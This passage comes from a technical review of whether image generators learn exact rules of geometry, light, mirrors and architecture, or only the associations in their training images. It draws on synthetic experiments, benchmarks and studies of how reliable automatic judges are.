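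Their diffusion transformer learned the rule for groups of two pixels after about 1,000 training steps, for groups of three after about 10,000 and for groups of four after about 100,000. It did not learn the rule for groups of nine or more within a million steps. The model started copying its training images after roughly 35 × N^1.14 steps, where N is the number of images, and the rule hardly affected this. For 4,096 images that is about 460,000 steps. After learning the rule and before starting to copy, the model produces pictures that are both correct and new. There is no such period if copying starts before the model learns the rule. With groups of six, for instance, copying started first when the model had 1,024 or 2,048 images, but it could learn the rule from larger sets.

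For small groups of pixels, the model may have memorized the permitted patterns instead of learning the rule. Only eight four-pixel patterns have an even number of black pixels, and 4,096 training images contain 36,864 four-pixel groups, so the model would have seen each permitted pattern thousands of times. Wang and colleagues indeed find that its new images mostly recombine groups it saw in training.

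The researchers also required a fixed number of pixels in the whole image to be one colour, and the model learned this counting rule about as fast as the rule for groups of two. A list cannot explain this result so easily, because if the number were 10 out of 36, about 254 million pictures would be correct. The researchers suggest that counting is easy because it only requires adding up pixels, whereas evenness depends on multiplying many of them together. The mathematical form of a rule therefore matters more than how far it reaches across the picture.

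*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) studies another exact rule, addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. It reports that diffusion models can learn this rule from images by grokking, meaning that they start to solve new cases long after they have fitted the training examples.

These results disprove any general claim that diffusion models cannot learn exact rules. They don't contradict Han and colleagues' measurements, because the tasks differ. If a pixel must be black or white, a slightly grey one can easily be changed to whichever is nearer. A shadow can have any length, so there is no similar way to correct one that is half a pixel too long. This may explain much of the difference in results, but confirming it would require an experiment that gradually increases the number of permitted shadow lengths.

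### Is a missing pair forbidden or just missing?

In the sun world, a model succeeds if it never draws a combination that is missing from its training images. Other researchers leave out combinations on purpose and test whether the model can draw them, so they count the same behaviour as a failure. In both cases, the training images don't show why a combination is missing, so a generator has to either draw it or avoid it without that information.

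In *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018) studied this question in GANs and in variational autoencoders, which learn to compress images and rebuild them. They first tested single properties, such as the number of dots in an image. When every training image contained six dots, the models drew between four and nine. When the training images showed discs that were either 30 or 40 per cent red, the models most often drew discs that were 35 per cent red, though no training image had that proportion. When the proportions were 30 and 90 per cent, the generated discs fell into two separate groups.

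They then varied the discs' size, position and share of red together, which gave about 2,000 possible combinations. Models trained on only 10 or 20 combinations generated almost exactly those, while models trained on around 100 also generated many new ones. Networks of 3 million and 24 million parameters behaved almost identically, and halving or doubling the number of images made no difference. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) reports a similar result for networks that recognise images, where the variety of combinations mattered more than the amount of data.

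Zhao and colleagues' clearest test used rendered scenes with two solid objects. In one version, the training images had four pairs of shapes and four pairs of colours, and a torus with a cone always came in blue and red. The models seldom drew this pair in other colours. In a version with nine pairs of each, the training images showed a cone with a cylinder in only two of the nine colour pairs, yet the models drew it in all nine almost equally often. The models still drew the rare shapes about as often overall as the training images showed them.

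The researchers note that this is a problem if the missing combinations are impossible, and give the example that swans are not black. Their example also shows that a missing combination can be possible. Australia has black swans, which were absent from European records for a long time because Europeans had not looked there.

### When small has always meant triangle

*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) studies the order in which a diffusion model learns new combinations of properties. Each image shows a circle or a triangle, red or blue, large or small, and a label specifies the shape, color and size to draw. The researchers trained the model on large red circles and on the three kinds of object that differ from these in one property.

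The model got shapes and sizes roughly right by the fourth pass through the data, but it kept drawing nearly everything red, the majority colour, until about the tenth. Around the twentieth pass, it could draw objects one change away from a training combination, such as a small blue circle. It could draw the small blue triangle, two changes away, only around the fortieth pass, and this ability appeared rather suddenly. Okawa and colleagues explain the suddenness by multiplying the chances of getting each property right. A model that gets each of three properties right half the time, independently, gets all three right 12.5 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent each, it gets all three right 73 per cent of the time. Some of the jump therefore comes from scoring all three properties together, although colour was also a bottleneck.

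In another experiment, they trained the model on large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small blue triangles, so the only small objects were triangles. When they asked for small circles, red or blue, the model drew small triangles. Further training with large blue triangles did not correct this. When they added small circles of one colour, the model could no longer draw some things it had previously drawn correctly. The model had learned to link the size label to shape as well, although the program that drew the training images set size and shape separately.

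*CoInD* (Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) uses images of coloured handwritten digits. Any digit can have any colour, but selection makes some pairs of digit and colour rare or absent in the training images, so the link between digit and colour is a dataset artefact by the definition used here. A classifier checks whether the generated images have the requested digit and colour.

| Pairs in the training images | Correct when asked for the pair | Correct when combining digit and colour separately |
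|---|---|---|
| All, equally often | 99.98% | 98.15% |
| All, unequally often | 99.98% | 86.10% |
| Only some | 33.14% | 7.40% |

For the last column, the researchers added together the model's separate directions for the digit and the colour. An uneven mixture of pairs lowered this score even when every pair appeared in training, because the direction for a digit also partly encoded its usual colours. But the model still produced rare pairs almost perfectly when asked for them directly. Performance collapsed only when some pairs were missing from training. The 33.14 per cent is an average over all pairs, including those the model had seen.

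*Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* (2025) reports the same kind of failure with faces. Models trained on images of blond men, and of men and women with other hair colours, could not reliably generate blond women. The models got the gender wrong or blended the attributes badly.

Gaudi and colleagues penalise the model during training for any dependence between digit and colour. This produced much more accurate combinations, but it works because they know that digit and colour are independent in their world. The same penalty on doors and walls would remove the effects of both photographers' preferences and builders' practice.

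### Several objects at once

Most of the experiments so far used only one or a few shapes, but even a wall with a door is at least two objects. In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) rendered scenes of up to ten solids and trained diffusion models of about 90 million parameters on three tasks: giving a sphere and a cube the right colours, placing one sphere at a given angle from another, and drawing a given number of spheres.

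Colours and angles were more than 90 per cent correct with 2,000 to 100,000 training images, even when some values were much more common than others. Counting was almost perfect with 2,000 images, because the model had memorised them, but accuracy dropped sharply at 10,000 and 50,000 before recovering at 100,000. Fixing the spheres to the cells of a grid made counting much easier. This may be why Wang and colleagues' model learned an exact count so quickly, since the pixels in their images cannot overlap, merge or move.

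To test new combinations, Jeong and colleagues paired ten values of one property with ten of another in a table and left one to eight of its diagonals out of training. Every value still appeared in training, but 10 to 80 of the 100 pairs did not. The more pairs were missing, the worse the models did on them. More training images helped but did not prevent the decline, which was smallest for pairs of colours and largest for pairs of a colour and an angle. The models might make a purple object red or blue, and wrong counts were usually off by one, but wrong angles followed no clear pattern.

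The researchers then used ten kinds of everyday object, two to a scene, with realistic shapes and objects partly hiding one another. When asked for two kinds that had never appeared together in training, the models often drew only one or got the second one wrong. If an image generator had seen doors only in certain kinds of wall, it might leave out the door when asked for a different kind of wall. That would look like a learned rule against putting doors in such walls, but the model might only be failing to combine the two.

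### What a well-matched door can show

"Stone walls take heavy doors" is a coarse rule. A generator can follow it by staying close to combinations it has seen, and it would follow it just as well with a very inaccurate estimate of how heavy the door should be.

Suppose builders made every door 40 per cent as high as its wall, while a generator made doors anywhere from 30 to 50 per cent as high. The generator would give a 5-metre wall a door between 1.5 and 2.5 metres high, and a 10-metre wall a door between 3 and 5 metres high. The higher wall would always have the higher door, yet individual doors would be wrong by up to a quarter. Only measuring the doors and walls would reveal this error, and the published examples of inserted doors don't include these measurements.

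Even if a generator always keeps to a pairing, the pairing may not be a rule of building. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, whether a model kept to a pairing depended on how many other combinations it had been trained on. By analogy, a generator trained on a few styles of church might never put a light door in a stone wall, while one trained on many styles might do so regularly, even if builders never did. The first generator would then seem to understand masonry better because it had been trained on fewer styles.

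Researchers could combine these designs in a synthetic version of the church census. One program would draw churches, giving plank doors to 60 per cent of those with stone walls. A second would discard pictures, as photographers and websites do, until the rate was 95 per cent. A generator trained on the remaining pictures would presumably put plank doors on about 95 per cent of its stone churches. The researchers could then test whether any of the methods in the preceding sections detects the surplus. Gaudi and colleagues come closest to this design, but the true dependence in their world is zero, so they could not test whether a model or a correction distinguishes a real dependence from an exaggerated one.

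### Do small models speak for large ones?

Okawa and colleagues compare their models to the mice and fruit flies of neuroscience, which suggest hypotheses about people but don't settle them. Han and colleagues' tests went no higher than 130 million parameters and 40,000 images, far below the scale of commercial text-to-image models. The small models that researchers asked for particular combinations had also trained on clean labels for the relevant properties, whereas a web caption may mention a church but not its door. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) finds that models recombine properties less well when the labels omit some of them.

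Some of the patterns seen at small scale also appear in larger models. Jeong and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3 further on 1,500 captioned images of realistic scenes. Training error fell for both spatial relations and counting, but the model got better at spatial relations and worse at counting. Han and colleagues found wrong shadows and reflections in images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, but they picked out faulty images to show, and newer systems have since appeared.

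A small model's success is stronger evidence about larger models than its failure is. If a small diffusion model learns an exact count, then this way of training does not prevent a model from learning exact rules, whatever the scale. But if it gets the length of a shadow wrong, we know only that this network failed with these images. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, larger networks learned rules sooner and larger training sets delayed copying, so both might help, though none of the networks learned the rule for groups of nine.

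Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, describe an effect that could weaken large models' ability to generalise in fine detail. In their controlled data, networks learn coarse structure early and independently of the particular sample, but they learn finer features later and depend increasingly on individual training examples to do so. This happens while the error on new images is still falling, so the usual sign that a model is generalising would not reveal it. For example, a church generator could learn from the whole collection that stone walls have heavy doors, but take the details of the ironwork from a few photographs.

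The exact rules are also harder to learn from photographs than from synthetic images. Han and colleagues' images always show the sun, the pole and the whole shadow, on level ground. In most outdoor photographs, the sun is outside the picture, the ground slopes or the shadow runs up a wall. A large model's training images may include millions of shadows, but only a small proportion of them would show enough to check a shadow's length against the rule.

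## Checking finished images against geometry and architecture

Unlike the rule for a shadow's length, some rules of geometry apply even when the ground isn't level and the scene's dimensions are unknown. A researcher can use a ruler to extend a few lines in any finished picture and check whether they meet where they should. This check requires neither the generator's weights nor its training images, so it also works on commercial systems.

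### Vanishing points and shadow lines

Lines that are parallel in a scene seem to meet at a single point in a picture of it, called their vanishing point. This follows from how a camera works. Place the camera at the origin, pointing along the Z axis, with focal length f. A point (X, Y, Z) in the scene appears in the picture at (fX/Z, fY/Z). The points along a straight line have the form (X₀ + sa, Y₀ + sb, Z₀ + sc), where (a, b, c) is the line's direction. As s grows, their position in the picture approaches

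(fa/c, fb/c)

The starting point (X₀, Y₀, Z₀) no longer appears, so all lines with the same direction converge on the same point in the picture, unless c is 0, in which case they stay parallel. The ridge, the eaves and the window sills along one side of a church should therefore all meet at one point when extended. Two lines nearly always cross somewhere, so the test needs at least three.

Shadows follow a similar rule. A lamp, the top of a post and the tip of the post's shadow lie on one straight line, because light travels in straight lines. A camera keeps straight lines straight, so in the picture the line through the shadow's tip and the post's top must also pass through the lamp. The sun's rays are practically parallel, so lines drawn this way for different objects meet at the sun's image, which is their vanishing point. When the sun is behind the photographer, the lines meet at the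 point opposite the sun.

Suppose the sun is at (0, 10) in a picture, the top of a post is at (2, 6), and the shadow ends at (6, 1). The line through the last two points passes 1.5 units below the sun, so the shadow is wrong. It would be right if it ended at (4.5, 1).

Every undistorted photograph obeys these rules, so the choice of training photographs can't create or hide them. For the same reason, a picture that follows the rules doesn't show whether the generator learned geometry or only imitated photographs very precisely. A picture that seems to break them may not be wrong, because builders can set two walls out of parallel and wide-angle lenses bend straight lines.

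*ControlVP* (Okumura, Shiohara and Yamasaki, 2025) shows buildings from DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6.1 and Stable Diffusion 2.1 whose parallel edges meet at several points instead of one. These are chosen examples, so they don't show how common the fault is. The errors in angle are usually small. A roof line that is one degree off misses a vanishing point 1,000 pixels away by about 17 pixels, which a casual viewer would hardly notice.

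### Detectors that never saw the pixels

Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023) went beyond individual examples in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, where they tried to tell generated images from photographs by geometry alone. They presented the work at a conference in 2024, and the image generators they studied are now several generations old.

The researchers captioned real photographs of rooms and streets and generated new images from the captions, mainly with a model called Kandinsky 3. They then trained three classifiers without giving them pixels. The first received the straight line segments in each image. The second received a perspective field, an estimate of how each position in the image is oriented relative to the horizon. The third received only the outlines of objects and their shadows.

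Sarkar and colleagues wanted to exclude images whose texture shows that they were generated, so they trained an ordinary classifier on pixels and focused on the images it misclassified or could not classify confidently.

They report results as AUC, which is the probability that a classifier rates a random generated image as more likely to be generated than a random photograph. Guessing gives 0.5. Across the tests, the three classifiers scored between 0.72 and 0.97. On images where the pixel classifier did no better than chance, the line-segment classifier scored highest for indoor scenes (0.82) and the perspective-field classifier scored highest for outdoor scenes (0.84).

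Sarkar and colleagues conclude that generators could not reliably reproduce the geometry of real images. But two sets of images can differ in their geometry without either breaking geometric rules. In the earlier experiments, depth maps alone were often enough to identify which collection a real image came from. The outdoor photographs in this study came from collections made for driving research, and captions rarely mention the camera's height or tilt, so a generator that drew perfect streets from a pedestrian's viewpoint would still have been easy to detect.

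Some of the study's results support this worry. Simple statistics, such as the number and average length of the line segments or the number of shadows, gave AUCs between 0.58 and 0.75, even though an image with fewer lines than usual is not geometrically wrong. The classifiers trained on Kandinsky also worked on images from DALL-E 3, Adobe Firefly and others, but not on those from DeepFloyd. A classifier trained on DeepFloyd images detected them but did poorly on images from other generators. If the classifiers were measuring violations of the same geometric rules, one would expect better transfer, although different generators may also make different kinds of mistake.

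The errors were real. Maps of the regions that influenced the classifiers highlighted two chairs lit from different directions and pedestrians whose shadows were inconsistent with each other. The AUC doesn't measure the share of images with such errors. Estimating that would require measuring how far the lines miss the point where they should meet, in both photographs and generated images.

### Hard prompts for the generators of 2026

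*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tests current generators on 801 difficult prompts in nine groups. One group covers physical consistency, such as whether water jets from different heights land at the right distances, and another covers space and three dimensions, including drawings in three-point perspective. Each picture must first pass easy checks, such as whether it contains the requested objects. The strict score is the percentage of tasks in which the picture also meets every hard requirement, while the relaxed score gives partial credit.

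| System | Physical, strict | Physical, relaxed | Spatial, strict | Spatial, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 5.1 | 15.4 | 1.3 | 12.2 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 8.1 | 23.7 | 18.4 | 34.6 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 25.0 | 39.4 | 12.5 | 34.3 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 13.8 | 30.8 | 9.9 | 23.7 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 13.1 | 33.8 | 11.2 | 30.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing by writing code | 25.6 | 43.0 | 26.7 | 48.3 |

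Hu and colleagues tried the tasks on five generators and threw out any that three or more of them solved completely, along with others that were too easy on average, so these low scores are not error rates for ordinary pictures. The physical group covers gravity and stress as well as light. The scores can still be used to compare systems, and newer models in the same family have mostly improved.

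When a language model rewrote the prompts, GPT-Image-2.5's strict physical score tripled, but its spatial score did not improve. A second run without rewriting gave 10.8 and 16.5, so the apparent fall on spatial tasks may be mostly chance. A language model can work out which jet lands farthest and write the answer into the prompt, but describing where every edge of a building should run is much harder. GPT-6 Astra avoids this problem by calculating coordinates in a program. It did best on the spatial tasks among the systems in the table, though its pictures were less attractive than GPT-Image-2.5's.

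Another benchmark, *Beyond Visual Quality* (Long, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the contrast between coarse and fine rules seen with the synthetic suns and shadows also appears in large models. It gave 16 generators a photograph of a room and an instruction such as moving the camera forward by 0.3 metres. Even when the new picture showed movement in the right direction, the size of the movement was wrong by more than 20 per cent in roughly 60 to 70 per cent of cases. Some of this error may be unavoidable, because a single photograph doesn't fix the scale of a room, and a doll's house can look the same as a real one. But scale doesn't affect turning the camera by a given angle, which was also among the instructions.

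### Light and mirrors in real photographs

Editing a photograph requires a generator to match light that is already there, whereas a generator that invents a whole scene can produce one with easy lighting. Giroux, Hilliard and colleagues (2026), in *Shedding Light*, used about 23,000 photographs of indoor scenes, each containing a real grey ball and lit by a flash from one of 24 directions. The researchers covered the ball with a flat disc, had 16 generators paint a matte grey ball there, and worked out the direction of the light from the shading on the painted ball. They could then compare it with the direction of the light on the real ball.

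This is close to the earlier idea of changing only the relevant cause. Most of the generators adjusted the ball's shading to how the light varied across the room, which Giroux and colleagues take as evidence that the generators do more than match the ball to its immediate surroundings. But the generators also favoured light from the front, and their errors grew as the true direction moved away from the front. That bias could well come from photographs, since people often take pictures with a flash on the camera or the sun behind them.

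Accuracy did not improve over the four years in which the 16 models appeared, although later models were larger and trained on more data. The test covers only shading on a ball under one dominant indoor light, so it provides little evidence about shadows on the ground outdoors.

There is indirect evidence that image generators have useful information about the direction of cast shadows. In *Where Did the Light Come From?*, Morita, Kitada and colleagues (2026) removed an object's shadow from photographs and asked vision-language models (language models that also accept images) where it should fall. The models did much better when an image generator, FLUX.1 Kontext, first drew the missing shadow and they read its direction from the drawing. The only options were left, right and towards the viewer, so this result again concerns the coarse rule.

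Mirrors are harder. A flat mirror shows what a camera would see if every point of the scene had a twin behind the glass. If the mirror lies in the plane n · x = d, where n is a direction of length 1 at right angles to the glass, the twin of a point P is

P′ = P − 2(n · P − d)n

Turning a mirror by 5 degrees turns the reflected view by 10, while a brick wall turned by 5 degrees looks almost the same. *Fill My Mirror* (Basson, Vainer and colleagues, 2026) gives this sensitivity as a reason mirrors are hard to learn from image statistics. Two bathrooms that look nearly identical can need very different reflections.

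The researchers blanked out the mirrors in 50 real photographs and had several systems fill them in. Much of what a mirror shows is outside the photograph, so many answers are acceptable for those parts. The researchers therefore gave a separate score for the pixels whose content the visible scene determines. In a set of synthetic rooms, these pixels made up only 15 per cent of the mirror on average.

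On those pixels in the real photographs, FLUX.1 Fill scored 13.7 decibels and Qwen-Image-Edit 10.2 (higher is better). These scores correspond to typical errors of about 21 and 31 per cent of the full brightness range. Basson and colleagues also built a system that estimates the room's geometry, calculates the reflection and uses FLUX.1 Fill to complete the rest. It scored 14.6 decibels on the photographs, and 21.9 on the synthetic rooms when given their exact geometry.

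The generators' reflections were often visibly inconsistent with the room, but the scores should be interpreted with some caution. Qwen-Image-Edit sometimes left the mirror blank, which is a failure to edit rather than a mistake about reflection. The score also compares images pixel by pixel, so a correct reflection that is a few pixels out of place gets a lower score. On real photographs, the small gap between FLUX.1 Fill and the system that calculates reflections is partly due to errors in the estimated geometry. FLUX.1 Fill dates from 2024, so newer generators may do better.

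The trial prompts behind GenOlympiad include a few tests of reflections on more recent models. GPT-Image-2 and a Seedream model both failed to draw keys hidden behind a bottle but visible in a bathroom mirror. Seedream correctly drew a puddle reflecting a whole cyclist whose back half was outside the frame, but GPT-Image-2 did not. In another bathroom scene, the prompt called for the mirror to reverse the left-to-right order of four objects on the counter, and both models did so. A real mirror facing the viewer keeps that order, so the reflections they drew were impossible. Success at following a prompt about mirrors is therefore not evidence that a model has learned how mirrors work.

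### Two historians and 600 pictures

No formula describes the conventions of building, so checking images against them takes people who know the buildings. Magrill, Gornstein and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture inside the mirage*, tested Adobe Firefly, DALL-E 3, Imagen 3, Microsoft Image Generator and Midjourney. They generated the images in January 2025, so these results also describe older systems than those in the table above.

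Twenty of the 30 prompts asked for a building in a named style, such as Byzantine, High Gothic or Bauhaus. The other ten asked for a single element, such as a mansard roof or a Doric capital (the plain, cushion-like top of a column). The study asked each platform for four pictures per prompt, 600 in all, but four failed to appear. Two architectural historians marked every picture as accurate or inaccurate against written criteria and settled disagreements by discussion.

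The best platform, Imagen 3, was accurate in 52 per cent of its pictures, and the worst, Microsoft's, in 32 per cent. The average was 42 per cent. Of the 150 sets of four pictures, 46 (just under 31 per cent) were entirely correct and 63 were entirely wrong. The share of entirely correct sets was 41 per cent for styles and elements the researchers classed as common and 4 per cent for rare ones.

In most sets, the four pictures were either all correct or all wrong, so a set gives little more information than a single picture. An accuracy of 42 per cent on one platform's 120 pictures would have a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points if the pictures were independent, but about 9 if each set counted as a single result. Even the gap between the best and worst platforms was not statistically significant.

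Two of the written criteria also have problems. The one for Carolingian architecture places it in the early fourth century, under Constantine, but the style is named after the dynasty of Charlemagne, who ruled about 450 years later. The one for reticulated masonry describes stone carved to look like worm tracks, which architects usually call vermiculated. A generator could lose marks for drawing either of these correctly. They account for 2 of the 30 prompts, so they could shift the average by at most about 7 points.

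About 5 per cent of the Doric and Ionic capitals were accurate, compared with 95 per cent of the Corinthian ones, the most ornate of the three classical types. Around 60 per cent of the Doric and Ionic pictures looked more like Corinthian capitals. Magrill and colleagues attribute this to a general tendency to add too much ornament. If so, the 95 per cent is not good evidence that the platforms have learned the Corinthian order, since a generator that drew a leafy capital for every request would score 100 per cent on the Corinthian ones.

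This study tests whether a generator can draw a named style, not whether it gives a building a suitable door without instructions. The historians noticed that pictures of the nineteenth-century Gothic Revival often looked like late medieval Gothic instead. Such a picture counts as inaccurate, even though a late medieval door would suit its late medieval wall. A picture can also pass because it has enough of the listed features, even if its door belongs to another century.

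To test whether a generator matches doors and walls by period, researchers could ask it for pictures of churches without naming a style, cut the door out of each picture, and have one group of historians date the doors and another date the walls. If the dates agreed more often for doors and walls from the same picture than from different pictures, the generator would be matching them. Historians would also have to date doors and walls from real churches for comparison, because many of those don't match.

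### How far to trust the judges

Few research teams can afford to hire historians, so most use detectors or vision-language models to evaluate the images. These are also trained networks, so they can learn the habits of their training images, just as generators can.

The untrained judges are poor at assessing shadows. Morita and colleagues took 458 photographs of objects with clear shadows and made a false version of each by mirroring the object together with its shadow and leaving the background unchanged. They showed both versions and asked which was physically correct.

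| Judge | Chose the correct shadow |
|---|---|
| People | 90.9% |
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 63.0% |
| GPT-5 | 54.1% |
| Guessing | 50.0% |

The same models were good at identifying the direction of a visible shadow, with GPT-5 answering correctly 88.1 per cent of the time when the choice was left or right. But the models could not relate the shadow to the light in the rest of the scene, so a benchmark that only asks them whether the shadows look right would be almost useless for judging a generator's shadows.

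Training a judge on examples raises its score, but the gain may come from shortcuts. In *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?*, Esfahani, Salem and colleagues (2026) rendered 500 scenes by computer, each in one correct version and ten others, each with a different fault, such as a missing reflection or a floating object. They trained the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5 to name the fault and scored it by macro-F1. This measure combines the share of each fault's cases that the model finds with how often it is right when it names that fault, averaged over all the labels.

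LLaVA-1.5 scored 64.0 per cent on new scenes with faults made in the same way as in training, and 52.4 per cent on scenes with unfamiliar objects, materials and lighting. It scored only 40.8 per cent when the scenes looked familiar but the faults were made by another method. For example, a program can create a wrong shadow by moving the light or by pasting in a shadow from a second rendering. The physical mistake was the same with either method, so the model must have relied partly on traces of how the program had made it.

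The naming score is harsh because some of the fault labels are very similar. In a pilot, the model almost always confused two kinds of shadow error with each other or with a missing shadow. But its score also fell, from 94.8 to 77.9 per cent, on the simpler question of whether anything was wrong. Esfahani and colleagues report these shifts only for LLaVA-1.5, an old model, so a newer model's score may fall less. The same weakness could affect the geometry classifiers that failed on DeepFloyd.

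Breaking a judgement into small visible steps helps a vision-language model check an image. In GenOlympiad, a program has the model mark the relevant objects, then draws help lines over the picture, such as an extension of a compass needle that should point at the sun, and calculates whether each line hits its target. On 117 hard questions, the model's answers agreed with people's 68.4 per cent of the time when it answered directly and 91.5 per cent of the time with help lines. People check vanishing points and shadows by hand in much the same way.

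The drawback is that Hu and colleagues drop a task when the program can't place its lines reliably. This happened more often with weaker generators, so their scores leave out more of the pictures that were hard to read.

*ImagenWorld* (Sani, Ku and colleagues, 2026) found that automatic judges agreed with people's rankings of image generators about as well as people agreed with one another, but were much less useful for locating specific errors. An overall ranking mixes geometry with attractiveness and everything else that people like.

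False alarms matter most when faults are rare. The trained LLaVA-1.5 flagged about 14 per cent of the faultless pictures even in its easiest test. Suppose a generator makes 100 pictures, 10 of which have a physical fault, and LLaVA-1.5 finds all 10. At that rate, it would also flag about 13 of the 90 good ones, so more than half of the reported faults would be false. Running it on real photographs of similar scenes would reveal the problem, because any fault it reported there would be a false alarm.

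## Asking for combinations that rarely occur

A picture of a plank door in a stone wall doesn't show whether the generator could have drawn a different door there. Asking for a light panelled door in a rough stone wall tests this. A generator that represents doors and walls separately should be able to follow the prompt, even if it has also learned which ones usually go together. If it has learned the stone wall and the plank door as a single pattern, it will tend to draw the plank door anyway, turn the wall to plaster, or blend the two kinds of door.

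A generator can draw a door in the sky on request without having learned that such doors are odd, so success is limited evidence that it has learned how objects fit their surroundings. The request should even be easiest for a generator that never linked doors to walls. Evidence of the link has to come from prompts that don't specify the type of door. A generator that puts plank doors in stone walls by default, but panelled ones on request, has learned the pairing and can also depart from it.

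### Butterflies, beehives and circular doors

Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues (2025) studied requests of this kind in *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts*. They define one concept as contextually contradicting another if the model associates the first with something that conflicts with the second. For example, image generators associate butterflies with flowers, so a request for a butterfly in a beehive often produces a butterfly on a flower. A real butterfly could enter a hive, so the conflict is only in the model's associations.

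The researchers used three sets of prompts. The 500 prompts in Whoops!, an existing collection, were made by describing two things that go together and replacing one with something less compatible. Whoops-Hard contains 100 of these that the researchers considered particularly difficult. For the third set, ContraBench, ChatGPT proposed prompts that fitted the definition, and people kept 40 that clearly expressed a contradiction. One asks for a house with a circular door.

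GPT-4o graded how well each picture matched its prompt on a scale from 20 to 100. A grade of 60 means the main subjects are present but an important attribute or action is missing or wrong. FLUX averaged 93.5 on simple prompts without contradictions, 78.9 on Whoops!, 57.2 on ContraBench and 44.3 on Whoops-Hard. The typical picture for a hard prompt therefore got something important wrong, although these averages don't give a failure rate.

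Huberman and colleagues trace the failures to associations learned in training. Their evidence is the model's attention maps, which record how strongly each word connects to each part of the picture. In a picture of a howling wolf, "howling" connects to the moon as well as the mouth. When the prompt asks for a woman writing with a dart, "writing" and "dart" both connect to the tool in her hand, but "writing" dominates and the model draws a pen.

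This explanation is plausible, but attention maps don't reliably show causes, and the researchers did not retrain a model on different pairings. *DOS* (2025) adds some evidence from captions, where objects with different usual backgrounds appear together less often than objects with similar backgrounds. The synthetic images provide stronger evidence that missing pairs cause such failures, because researchers deliberately removed the pairs.

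FLUX also often switched to a cartoon style for unrealistic prompts, such as a kangaroo delivering mail on a bicycle, even when the prompt asked for a realistic picture. This could mean the model has learned that the scene is odd, but it could equally be another habit of the training images, since most pictures of kangaroos on bicycles are presumably cartoons.

### Changing the prompt while the picture forms

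As a remedy, Huberman and colleagues propose changing the prompt during denoising and leaving the generator as it is. GPT-4o checks the request for a contradiction and writes up to three prompts for the generator to use in turn. Given a prompt for a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday, FLUX draws a night scene with a moon. If the prompt for the first few steps has a dog and a bird instead, FLUX lays out a daytime scene. The original prompt then turns the dog into a wolf and the bird into a bat, and the scene stays in daylight. When the first steps used a rat instead of a bird, the result was a sitting wolf with bat wings. Rats don't fly, so the layout had nothing in the air that could become a bat.

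| Model | Whoops! | Whoops-Hard | ContraBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 78.9 | 44.3 | 57.2 |
| FLUX with staged prompts | 85.1 | 62.1 | 66.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 82.6 | 55.7 | 57.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 with staged prompts | 85.9 | 64.4 | 65.3 |

GPT-4o both wrote the staged prompts and graded the pictures, which could have favoured the method. But people also chose the method's pictures over plain FLUX's in 81 per cent of comparisons when asked which matched the prompt better. The method did not help with a bouquet placed upside down in a vase or a glove with six fingers, which the researchers attributed to the generator's general weakness with orientation and counting.

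The instructions to GPT-4o are based on the assumption that, out of 50 steps, the layout and main areas of colour are set in steps 0 to 2, shapes and poses in steps 3 to 6, and each object's identity and material in steps 7 to 10. Moving the switches by up to one step made almost no difference to the score on Whoops-Hard, but moving them by up to two lowered it to 58.5. So the usual context seems to be set very early, and an object's identity later.

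The method's success also means that a failed request is weak evidence of a fused pattern. FLUX could draw a wolf at midday when the word "wolf" was left out until the layout had formed. Similarly, a request for a panelled door in a stone church might fail only because the words "stone church" have already produced a low, pointed opening. Researchers could test this by starting with a plaster church that has a panelled door and switching the wall to stone once the shapes are settled. If the panels survived, that would show the generator can treat door and wall separately.

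Kang and Zwicker's work on video generators suggests that early decisions are not always final. Text-conditioned diffusion models usually exaggerate the effect of the prompt, a technique called guidance. At each step the model predicts the noise with the prompt and without it, then goes further in the direction of the difference:

ε = ε_none + w · (ε_prompt − ε_none)

The guidance strength w is usually above 1. *DCR* (Kang and Zwicker, 2026) adds a third prediction, made from an ordinary version of the prompt, such as "a tropical beach" for "a snowy beach". It then removes the part of the guidance that lies along the difference between this prediction and the guided one.

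They tested the correction on 400 prompts for possible but rare scenes. GPT-4o judged that the video generator Mochi drew the common alternative in 47 per cent of its videos without the correction and 31 per cent with it. The correction is inactive for the first fifth of the steps, so parts of Mochi's scenes must still have been undecided after that. Correcting at full strength from the first step worked less well, with the common alternative in 35.5 per cent of videos, because it disrupted the structure of the scene. The two studies' step counts are hard to compare because different models can spread the noise differently over their steps.

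### Unusual pairings in newer models

*Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten openly available models on 113 rare pairs of concepts and their common counterparts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored between 0.92 and 0.99 on the common pairs and between 0.80 and 0.90 on the rare ones. FLUX.2-dev, for example, fell from 0.99 to 0.90. Rarity made the task harder, but the models still drew most rare pairs well. A vision-language model judged the images, and its own learned associations may bias it toward identifying the usual object. The rare pairs may also contain objects that are harder to draw.

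The models did much worse when the prompt changed a law of nature. Each of the study's 1,092 scenarios has three versions. To take an invented example, the first version might ask for ice cubes in a glass of water. The second would add that ice is denser than water and lies at the bottom. The third would give only the changed density, and the model would have to infer where the ice lies.

| Model | Ordinary scene | Changed law, result stated | Changed law only |
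|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
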